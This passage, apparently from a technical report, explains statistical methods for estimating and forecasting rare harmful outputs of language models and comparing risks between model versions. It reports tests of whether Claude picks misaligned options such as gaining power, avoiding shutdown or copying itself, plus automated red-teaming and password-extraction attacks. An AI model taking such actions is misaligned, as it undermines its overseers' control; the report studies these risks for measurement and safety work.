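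### Rewriting answers with a Markov chain

A weighted ensemble never goes back to change what it has written. The five University of Nottingham physicists behind *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* do this repeatedly. Their method is a random walk like the one in MHIS, but over answers instead of prompts. Each step cuts the current answer at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. Let s be a numerical score that rises toward the rare behavior, and let b set how strongly the walk favors high scores. For answers of a fixed length, the walk accepts the new version with probability

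min(1, exp(b × (s_new − s_old))).

The walk always moves to a new version with a higher score, and sometimes to one with a lower score. The physicists increase b in stages, discard the stages where separate walks give different results, combine the rest with ordinary samples, and reweight all the samples to recover the original probabilities.

They applied this to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the walk reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did. The tails of the distributions were far from Gaussian, which is another reason not to estimate rare probabilities by fitting a Gaussian. Some of the tail estimates still changed substantially when the walks ran twice as long, so they consider the estimates likely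 to be right only to the order of magnitude. Strongly biased walks also got stuck on text that repeated one syllable dozens of times.

Yang and colleagues object that nobody had independent values for the tails, so the lowest estimates were unconfirmed. They also ran the method on their own single-token events, with 1.38 times the computation their own method used, and found that it was accurate for moderately rare events but found no instances of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this failure to the method's small steps, which make it hard for the walk to reach a separate group of failing answers.

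The physicists' paper, which predates this test, describes part of the problem. It says that a bias toward a yes-or-no event doesn't work because the walk needs a score that improves gradually, and it recommends a smooth substitute. It also says that the walk rarely changes the beginning of an answer. Only about one cut in 100 can change the opening of a 100-token answer, and the walk will usually reject the new answer because it has lost nearly everything that made the score high. This would be a serious weakness when studying a chatbot whose first words decide whether it refuses. The paper suggests several remedies that its experiments did not use, including walks that swap answers with each other and models that can rewrite the middle of a text.

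### Choosing a method

An outside investigator has fewer options than the company because steering and training both require the model's weights. The Markov chain requires only the model's answers and an interface that can continue a partly written one. A weighted ensemble that sorts answers by a score for the text has the same requirements.

Reusing samples matters after an incident, when people may still disagree about whether a partial recipe counts. Liu and colleagues note that their samples give an unbiased estimate under any new definition, while methods that rely on a proposal may fail. The company would only have to judge the same answers again. In principle, it could also reweight answers from a steered or trained copy for a new event. But if the new event includes answers that the copy rarely gives, the sample will probably miss them, and any that appear will have very large weights.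 A weighted ensemble also becomes less precise for a new event, because its sampling was directed toward the old one.

| Method | Access needed | Examples of the failure needed | Rarest event verified | Reuse for a redefined event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Yes, to build the steering and tune the proposal | About 10⁻⁴ | Only if the copy also produces the new event |
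| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | No, but it needs a smooth search signal | About 10⁻⁹ for single tokens, 10⁻⁶ for three tokens | Only if the copy also produces the new event |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers, plus activations if these sort the bins | None for training | No figure to compare; the motivating example is 10⁻⁵ | Yes, unbiased but less precise |
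| Markov chain (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*) | Ability to continue partial answers | No, but it needs a gradual score | About 10⁻⁵, in Yang and colleagues' test | Only if the walk also visited the new event |

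## Forecasting rare behavior across many queries

Knowing p(x) for the incident prompt and a few rewordings doesn't help much in predicting how the model will respond to other users' future prompts, some of which may be far riskier. Jones and colleagues' Gumbel-tail method uses a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more. They estimate the elicitation probability of each query in the set, fit a line to the ten highest after a change of scale, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

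The forecast uses the queries' elicitation probabilities, which counting ignores. If 1,000 queries produce no recipe, the count is zero whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability is one in 100 or one in a billion. Like QLD, the method needs only a sample of queries, so the company could use its logs.

### Fitting and extending the line

All logarithms in the method are natural logarithms. It works as follows:

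1. Draw m queries from the input distribution and estimate p(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with the probability. It is about −3.0 for p = 10⁻⁹, −1.9 for p = 10⁻³ and 0.4 for p = 0.5.
3. Sort the scores, and take i / (m + 1) as the share of all queries that score above the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares for the ten highest scores, using ordinary least squares.
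5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues do not state the formula in step 3. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum inferred it from one of Jones and colleagues' plots.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The fitted line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

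−log n = a Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

This result appears in Jones and colleagues' paper with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. In the example below, using the printed sign would change the forecast from 0.02 to 0.99.

Let P(n) be the elicitation probability that corresponds to the score Q(n). Undoing the change of scale gives

−log P(n) = exp(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

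Since a is negative, −log P(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold, which is the power law Jones and colleagues report.

### Three measures of risk

The method uses P(n) to forecast three measures of risk. Two of them, behavior frequency and aggregate risk, are the last two quantities in the earlier table of rare-event probabilities.

| Measure | Meaning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
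| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries | P(n) |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ | 1/n′, where n′ is the number for which P(n′) = τ |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once | Simulated by drawing n elicitation probabilities |

The simulation of aggregate risk draws most of its probabilities from the evaluation set and uses the fitted line only for the top 1/m of the distribution. Averaging these probabilities instead of combining them would give the average failure probability, which is what the company mainly wants.

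### A worked example

Suppose the company evaluates 1,000 queries on one version of its model. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻³. To keep the arithmetic simple, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten.

In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so it shrinks by a quarter for each tenfold increase in queries. (The base doesn't affect this ratio.) The next two steps take it to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The forecast failure rate for the riskiest of 100,000 queries, the top 0.001%, is therefore 10^(−1.69), or about one in 50, compared with about one in 1,000 for the riskiest of the first 1,000.

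With 1,000 queries, the figure for the top 0.1% depends on a single query and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it were 5 × 10⁻⁴, −log p would shrink by only 17% per step:

| Forecast | Top 0.1% at 10⁻³ | Top 0.1% at 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability reached by the top 0.001% | 0.020 | 0.006 | 3.6-fold |
| Share of queries above 0.05 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 88-fold |
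| What the top 1% add to the average failure probability | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9-fold |

The behavior frequency changes most because the threshold of 0.05 lies far beyond the data. A slightly different slope moves the point where the line crosses the threshold from one query in 800,000 to one in 70 million. The average changes much less, since queries beyond the top 0.001% contribute only about 6% of it in the first case. The average is therefore better than the behavior frequency for computing a risk ratio.

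The example also shows why the company should run both versions of the model on the same queries. Two identical models could appear to differ 88-fold in how often they show the behavior if one evaluation set contained a slightly riskier query than the other. On the same queries, identical models have identical elicitation probabilities and so identical lines.

### Why the line might be straight

The method's name comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard distributions, one of which is the Gumbel distribution. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above a high score ψ is approximately exp(−(ψ − μ)/β). Its logarithm is −ψ/β + μ/β, a straight line in ψ with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β. The quantile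 formula then becomes Q(n) = μ + β log n, which confirms that b needs a plus sign.

Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel form by analogy. When developers train language models with more computation, the logarithm of the model's average error falls along a roughly straight line. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of search, so its results might improve in a similar way. The analogy makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

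The line may bend over the range being forecast even if the maximum does tend toward a Gumbel distribution. Maxima from a bell curve tend toward a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a bell curve's tail bends downward at every finite distance. If the scores in the example followed a bell curve through the same two points, the top 0.001% would reach about 0.012, so the forecast of 0.02 would be 1.7 times too high.

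### Tests on Anthropic's models

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet meant only to be helpful. They removed queries that already contained the key ingredient or technique. They then measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would each reply with a specific harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model gives exactly. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

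They also tested whether a model would choose a misaligned action, meaning one that gains power, avoids shutdown or copies the model elsewhere. The "queries" were 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions under these instructions, and the elicitation probability was the probability of the misaligned option.

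As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They call this the log-normal method. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Test | Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Key word, given the start of the sentence | Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
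| Harmful sentence, from 1,000 queries | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choice | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice | Behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method beat the baseline in every row, but several of its errors are large for attribution. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error, from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. In their summary on Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but those were forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

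The behavior-frequency forecasts for the key word were wrong by a factor of about six on average. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, the error fell to a factor of about 2.4, so much of it came from which queries happened to be in each set. A company with only one small set can't reduce the error this way.

The tiny errors for the worst misaligned choice are less impressive than they look, because some system prompts made the misaligned option very likely. When the forecast and the true value are both close to 1, they can't differ by much on a logarithmic scale. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set raised the misaligned option above 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

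The forecasts of worst-query risk for the harmful sentence were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues compare the 34% with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. But the forecast is P(n), the probability that one query in n exceeds. Even a perfect value of P(n) would be too low in about 63% of tests, because the highest probability among n queries exceeds it that often. The tendency to overestimate is therefore stronger than the comparison with 50% suggests.

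### Forecasting from repeated answers

Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but Angell and colleagues criticize the method for leaving out every other wording of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test without this shortcut. They sampled 100 answers (or 500 for some substances) from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted how many mentioned the key ingredient or technique. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would not rise. When that probability started below one half and later rose above it, the forecasts predicted the rise 75% of the time.

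However, these failures were fairly common. With 500 answers per query, the smallest nonzero probability that counting can give is 0.002. If a query produces no failures, its estimated probability is zero, which has no finite score. The company therefore needs failures on at least ten queries to fit the line, and its old model, which supplies the baseline, may never produce any.

A more efficient method for estimating one query's probability could fill this gap. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, and Angell and colleagues suggest their steered estimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest GA-AMLS, but someone would have to adapt it first, because it estimates how often random prompts lead a deterministic model to a token, whereas the forecast needs the probability of a random failure for each fixed prompt.

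### Comparing two forecasts

Jones and colleagues compare two forecasts in one experiment, though they never forecast the same risk for two versions of a model. The experiment concerns automated red-teaming, in which one model writes queries meant to make another misbehave. A red-teamer with a fixed budget can buy many queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecasts are meant to predict which choice will produce the single riskiest query.

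Across 223 combinations of budget, price and evaluation size, the forecast picked the right generator 63% of the time. Always picking the generator that was most often the right choice would have been correct 54% of the time. When the two generators' true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

An investigator needs to know how large the ratio between the two risks is, which is harder than knowing which risk is larger. Even when the true ratio was above 100, the forecasts ranked the wrong risk higher in about one comparison in five. If the company's fine-tuning had raised the worst-query risk 100-fold, an investigator using forecasts with this error rate might conclude that it had made the model safer.

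The company's comparison should be somewhat easier than the red-teamer's in one respect. Jones and colleagues found that the method's overestimates grow with the length of the extrapolation, which affects the red-teamer because they compare forecasts for different numbers of queries. For a risk ratio, both forecasts would start from the same queries and extend to the same n, so part of the overestimate should cancel. How much cancels depends on how similar the two lines are, and nobody appears to have measured it.

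### Forecasting without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from their estimates for reworded queries. They wanted the probability that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold, then for independent queries

Pr[highest of n exceeds τ] = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

F was estimated directly from an evaluation set, without assuming a shape for the tail. Suppose that three of 2,318 evaluated queries are above the threshold. The forecast probability that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above it is then 1 − (1 − 3/2,318)^1,000, or about 0.73.

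To test this, Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions into an evaluation set (30%) and a set standing in for deployment (70%). They report that the forecasts closely matched the deployment set at different thresholds. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the test required almost no extrapolation. And if they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every question had wordings in both sets. The result therefore applies to new wordings of familiar questions and provides little evidence about new questions.

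This approach also fails when no evaluated query is above the threshold, which is when the company most needs a forecast. The estimate of F(τ) is then 1, so the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. The Gumbel-tail method avoids the zero by assuming a shape for the tail. Angell and colleagues point out that their estimates could improve that method's forecasts, but they did not try combining the two.

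### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method independently in 2026. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They fitted the line to the ten prompts with the highest probabilities out of 44, then forecast the highest probability in larger sets. They repeated this 200 times for each of eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

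For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, by a factor of between 5 and 246 at the model's worst size. The largest error came from the largest Gemma model, but neither family showed a consistent trend with model size. The test was harsh, since it used 44 prompts, less than half of Jones and colleagues' smallest evaluation set, and these are the worst results for each model. It still shows that the method doesn't give a safe upper bound, even though it generally overestimated in the Anthropic tests.

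Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts:

- Sampling noise. The ten highest scores vary by chance. The usual way of assigning shares to them also makes forecasts too high on average, which may explain some of the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found.
- Curvature. If the tail is heavier than the line assumes, the forecast is too low. If it is lighter, as with the bell curve above, the forecast is too high.
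- Missing kinds of query. If a rare and risky kind of query appears in deployment but not in the evaluation set, the line describes only the other queries and the forecast is too low.

Fitting the line to more than ten scores often reduces the noise, but the line then covers a wider stretch of the tail, where curvature matters more. A larger evaluation set doesn't always remove the bias either. In another test with WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum kept the deployment set ten times as large as the evaluation set. For the probability of an offensive first word, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that the scores level off near an upper limit while the line keeps rising.

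The most serious problem for attribution is that the evaluation set may lack some kinds of query, just as missing triggers were the most serious problem for activation extrapolation. If fine-tuning changed the model's behavior only on one kind of prompt, which makes up one query in 100,000, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none. When it contains none, both lines are the same and the estimated risk ratio is 1.

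The company could use the incident prompt to reduce this problem. It could collect other prompts of the same kind, estimate from its logs how common they are, and evaluate them separately from the rest. It could then calculate each version's overall average failure probability by weighting the two groups' averages by how common each group is. The evaluation would still miss any other risky kinds of prompt.

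### When the queries change

Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. They hope that past queries will usually represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts came from the other kinds.

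Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of average difference and still have very different tails, so checking that the two sets of queries look similar overall is not enough. Their construction makes about two queries in every N much riskier. For large N, this barely changes the distribution as a whole, but it determines the score that one query in N exceeds.

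A limit on how much more common risky queries can become is more useful. Suppose the company has good reason to think that queries above any high risk level will be at most three times as common next month as in its sample. Then the score exceeded by one in n of next month's queries is no higher than the score exceeded by one in 3n queries of the sampled kind, so the company can forecast for 3n queries instead of n. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.020 to 0.034. The adjustment accounts for the change in queries but not for errors in the line itself.

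When attributing a past failure, the company can avoid much of this problem by sampling queries from the relevant period's logs and running both versions on them.

### Use by developers

Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and refitting the line as new queries arrive, which would shorten the extrapolation. They did not test forecasts for deployments more than about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set, because measuring the true values would have taken too many resources. A developer that evaluates 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extrapolate over six orders of magnitude.

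As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no public account of a developer basing a release decision on such a forecast. OpenAI has instead simulated deployment to estimate how common a behavior will be. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this simulation becomes too imprecise once the behavior is rare enough. That paper presents RARETRAP, which estimates the probability of a behavior without access to the model's internals and describes the kinds of prompts that cause the most severe cases. Like importance sampling over prompts, it needs an explicit probability distribution for the prompts.

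Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split the queries into a small set and a large one, forecast the large set's highest scores from the small set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. A variant designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on new sets of toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets. A developer could use this training before release to make a later forecast more accurate. It wouldn't help the company investigate the recipe, because retraining either version of the model would change the probabilities the company is trying to compare.

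## Checking estimates that counting cannot confirm

Suppose the company estimates that its old model gives the toxic-gas recipe with probability 10⁻⁸. Confirming this to within 10% by counting would take about ten billion runs. Other checks take less compute, but they can only show that an estimate is wrong, so the company needs to know which errors each check misses.

### Starting with events common enough to count

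The company should first try its method on broader events that it can also estimate by plain sampling. For the old model, it might start with any mention of the key ingredient, then move to answers that name every ingredient. Ten hits are enough to notice a threefold error, so a test at a probability of 10⁻³ takes about 10,000 runs. Each tenfold drop in probability requires ten times as many runs. If the method's estimates are 10% too high at 10⁻³, 50% too high at 10⁻⁴ and three times too high at 10⁻⁵, the company should not trust the method at 10⁻⁸.

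Common events also help choose a method's settings. Wu and Hilton set λ, which controls how strongly importance sampling favors high-scoring tokens, by trying nine values on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. For ITGIS on the letter template, the best value was 0.30 on the two-layer model and 3.34 on the four-layer model, so the company should choose settings separately for its two versions.

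These tests miss errors that appear only at lower probabilities. Parulekar and Liu chose the prior for GA-AMLS using tokens in the same range, where it clearly beat a Gaussian prior, but it still led to severe underestimates for some rarer tokens.

### Repeating the estimate

Next, the company should repeat the estimate with fresh samples. If the results vary widely, it needs more samples or a better proposal. Results that agree closely can still be wrong. In the toy case with two routes to the output, nearly every set of 1,000 prompts gave about half the true value. If the company uses a trained copy as its proposal, it should also repeat the training, because new samples from the same copy will miss whatever the training missed.

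Repeating the estimate with a different method is a stronger check if the two methods have different weaknesses. ITGIS and MHIS both follow the gradient of the target's logit, and QLD and GA-AMLS both rely on the final activations, so the methods in either pair could produce the same wrong estimate. For a fixed prompt, a trained copy and a weighted ensemble are a better pair because the ensemble draws every token from the original model.

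The company can also test the copy directly by calculating the importance weight that each of the ensemble's failures would have had as a sample from the copy. Suppose the copy's own failures have weights near 10⁻⁸, but one of the ensemble's failures would have had a weight of 10⁻³. The copy then produces that answer 100,000 times too rarely relative to its usual failures. This test would reveal a neglected route even if the two estimates agreed, but not a route that both methods missed.

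### Effective sample size

Importance weights can also show when an estimate depends on too few samples. The effective sample size of the failures is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of failure i. It equals the number of failures if all the weights are the same, and it is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. With N samples in total, the estimated relative standard error is √(1/n_eff − 1/N), or roughly 1/√n_eff.

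Suppose the company draws 200 answers from a trained copy and 100 of them are failures. Ninety-nine have a weight of 10⁻⁸ and one has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimated probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the single heavy answer supplies two-thirds of it. The effective sample size is

(99 + 200)² / (99 + 200²) ≈ 2.2,

in units where the common weight is 1. The relative standard error is 67%, about what two or three equally weighted failures would give. Without the heavy answer, the estimate would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

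Suppose the heavy kind of answer makes up one in 200 of the copy's answers on average. A batch of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. In such a batch all the failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is about 100 and the standard error is about 7%. The estimate is only a third of the true value, yet it looks far more reliable than the more accurate estimate from the batch that included the heavy answer. If that kind of answer were 100 times rarer in the copy's output and had 100 times the weight, 99% of batches would miss it.

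Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem of unseen routes in their training procedure. A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to reject an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence for it.

The formula also assumes independent samples. MHIS takes small steps from prompt to prompt, so its weights can look similar just because the recorded prompts are nearly identical. For a weighted ensemble, counting the different early partial answers that led to the final failures is more useful.

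### Reference probabilities

Researchers who test these methods need the true probabilities, or at least good reference values. For ordinary harmful answers, counting soon becomes too imprecise to provide them. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 10⁻³, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote but give the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which appears to be a misprint because it is below the lower limit. With one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, the interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so its limits differ by a factor of more than 200.

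Ten thousand samples therefore can't confirm an estimate of 10⁻⁶. If the estimate is right, there is a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers. But by the 3/n rule, seeing none is also compatible with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times higher. Counting can still expose a severe underestimate, because 10,000 samples would contain about ten harmful answers if the true probability were 10⁻³. When Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling, they raised every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, so an estimate of 10⁻¹² would have looked no worse than one of 10⁻⁶.

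The single-token events that Yang and colleagues chose avoid this problem. To get a reference value, they sample ordinary answers from the original model and, for each one, add up

Σ P(target token comes next | text so far),

over every position up to and including the token's first appearance, or over the whole answer if the token never appears. The average of these sums is exactly the probability that the token appears at least once. Suppose the model gives the token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions. The answer then contributes 10⁻⁹ to the average, even though the token never appears in it. Each answer also provides values for every other token in the vocabulary at no extra cost.

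The reference estimates for the rarest reported events have relative standard errors of 0.74% for GPT-2 Small with 50-token answers and 1.32% for Gemma-2 with 10-token answers.

The company could run the same test on its chat model to check its method at a probability of 10⁻⁸ without billions of runs. But no similar formula exists for a working recipe, so the test would show only that the method can estimate the probability of a rare word in that model's answers.

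### Fitting before scoring

Published scores can make a method look more accurate than it would be in an investigation. Wu and Hilton scored their methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite when the estimate is zero, and many of their estimates were zero. Before scoring, they therefore replaced each estimate x with

a·xᶜ + b,

and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each model, method and input distribution. The constant b turns zeros into small positive numbers. The other two constants correct systematic errors, so a method whose estimates were always exactly 30 times too high would get a perfect score with a = 1/30.

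They limited overfitting through leave-one-out validation, fitting the constants to all the tokens but one, scoring the remaining token and repeating this for each token. A token's true probability therefore doesn't affect its own correction. But as Parulekar and Liu point out, the correction still depends on the known probabilities of the other tokens, and the company has no such probabilities for rare recipes. It could fit the constants to common events instead, but that would work only if the method made the same kind of error at 10⁻⁸ as at 10⁻³. QLD doesn't, since it overestimates most for the rarest tokens.

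### A loss that allows zero estimates

Zero estimates are a problem for answers as well as for prompts. Angell and colleagues report a harm probability of exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B on a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 0.14 on the worst rewording of that query. At temperature 1, a model gives every possible answer some probability, so the true probability of harm can't be zero.

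Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss to score such estimates without correcting them first. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

L = p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral is zero when the estimate is exact and grows as the estimate moves away from the truth in either direction. The three settings do different jobs:

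- α sets the relative cost of underestimates and overestimates. At 1.5, an error by a given factor costs about the same in both directions. Higher values make underestimates more costly.
- γ gives rarer events more weight. At zero, a tenfold error costs about the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵.
- ε is a small positive number that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

With γ at zero and ε small enough to ignore, the losses for a tenfold error are:

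| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Use that Parulekar and Liu suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 | None |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Comparing methods |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | Overseeing the safety of a product |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 | Auditing catastrophic risks, with γ between 1 and 2 |

When α is 2 and ε is zero, this is the Itakura–Saito loss.

The loss for a zero estimate depends heavily on ε. For a true probability of 10⁻⁸, α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used with it (3.5 × 10⁻¹²), a zero estimate gives a loss of about 103, which is 35 times the loss for a tenfold error. Dividing ε by 100 would increase the loss for a zero estimate about tenfold. An average loss is therefore hard to interpret unless the settings are stated, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

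### Quantile log error

Yang and colleagues use a score that is easier to interpret, the quantile log error. They repeat an estimate many times, calculate |log₁₀(p̂ / p)| for each repeat and report the 95th percentile. A score of 1 means 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, so the score is infinite if more than 5% of the estimates are zero.

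They chose this over the more common mean squared relative error, which is the average of (p̂/p − 1)². An estimate 100 times too high gives a squared relative error of 9,801, while an estimate of zero gives only 1. A few extreme overestimates can therefore determine the average, and an experiment may have too few repeats to produce any.

In the toy case with two routes, nearly every estimate is about half the true value, which gives a squared relative error of 0.25, but about one in 8,000 is nearly 4,000 times too high. These rare overestimates raise the true mean squared relative error to about 1,900, yet an evaluator who repeated the estimate 100 times would almost always calculate about 0.25. The quantile log error is about 0.36, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3, and 100 repeats would measure it fairly well.

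However, this score ignores the worst 5% of estimates, and calculating it requires the true probability. The company can measure how much its estimates vary, but not how far they are from the truth.

### Which direction of error is cautious

Overestimating the probability of a failure is usually the safer mistake in a release decision. It may cause a delay or unnecessary work, whereas an underestimate could expose users to the failure. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest high values of α for safety audits.

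In attribution, an overestimate can do harm. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the recipe four times in a million and the old one once in a million, so that the risk ratio is 4. The table shows what happens when only one of the two estimates is wrong:

| Error | Estimated risk ratio | Fraction of attributable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.75 |
| Baseline four times too high | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline four times too low | 16 | 0.94 |
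| Factual probability four times too high | 16 | 0.94 |
| Factual probability four times too low | 1 | 0 |

Overestimating only the baseline probability makes the fine-tuning look harmless. A company that wanted to avoid blame for its fine-tuning could choose a method that overestimates rare events and call it cautious, because the same method would be cautious for assessing risk before a release.

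An investigator who wants to be cautious about blaming the fine-tuning should prefer errors that make p1 too low and p0 too high, and the opposite errors if the aim is to be cautious about clearing it. When using the Shifted-Power Bregman loss to choose a method, an investigator who is cautious about blame should set α below 1.5 for p1 and above 1.5 for p0. These settings should be fixed before the investigator sees either estimate, because changing them afterward could change which method looks best and therefore which version of the model is blamed.

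## Combining two estimates into a risk ratio

The company now has estimates of p1 and p0, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Dividing one by the other combines their errors. With errors of that size, only a large risk ratio can still be informative.

### How the errors combine

Errors that multiply are easier to handle as logarithms, because

log₁₀ RR = log₁₀ p1 − log₁₀ p0.

If the two errors are independent and roughly normal on this scale, the squares of their 95% margins add. Take a margin of 1.2 orders of magnitude for each estimate, about what Yang and colleagues achieved with 128 samples for rare single-token events on GPT-2 Small. The margin for the ratio is then

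√(1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.7 orders of magnitude,

which is a factor of 50 in either direction.

| Estimated risk ratio | 95% range | Fraction of attributable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 to 200 | −11 to 0.995 |
| 100 | 2 to 5,000 | 0.5 to 0.9998 |
| 1,000 | 20 to 50,000 | 0.95 to 0.99998 |
| 10,000 | 200 to 500,000 | 0.995 to 0.999998 |

An estimated ratio of 4 is too uncertain to show whether the fine-tuning made the recipe more or less likely. An estimated ratio of 10,000 is just as uncertain on the logarithmic scale, but the fraction of attributable risk, which can't exceed 1, stays above 0.99 throughout the range of plausible ratios.

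The estimated ratio must exceed a threshold multiplied by the error factor to show that the true ratio is above that threshold. With an error factor of 50, the company needs an estimated ratio of at least 100 to pass the threshold of 2 from the radiation example, and at least 500 to show that the fine-tuning accounts for 90% of the failures. Rough estimates can therefore support the claim that a change caused nearly all the failures of some kind, but not that it doubled a small risk or caused 60% of the failures rather than 80%.

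Ranking two fine-tuned versions against the same old model doesn't require estimating the baseline probability p0. Dividing one version's risk ratio by the other's cancels p0, so only errors in the two factual probabilities affect the comparison.

The ratio's margin is also smaller if the company can measure p1 by counting. With a hundred failures, p1 has a margin of less than 0.1 orders of magnitude, so the ratio's margin is about the same as the baseline's, a factor of 16. If the estimated ratio is 100, the range is about 6 to 1,600. More runs of the fine-tuned model would barely narrow this range, so the company should use its remaining compute on the old model.

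These ranges are probably too optimistic for a real investigation. The error of 1.2 orders of magnitude is an average over many events, and it is larger for some of them. Importance sampling's errors can also fall mostly in one direction. In the toy case with two routes, nearly every estimate was too low. If a baseline estimate is usually too low, the risk ratio is usually too high.

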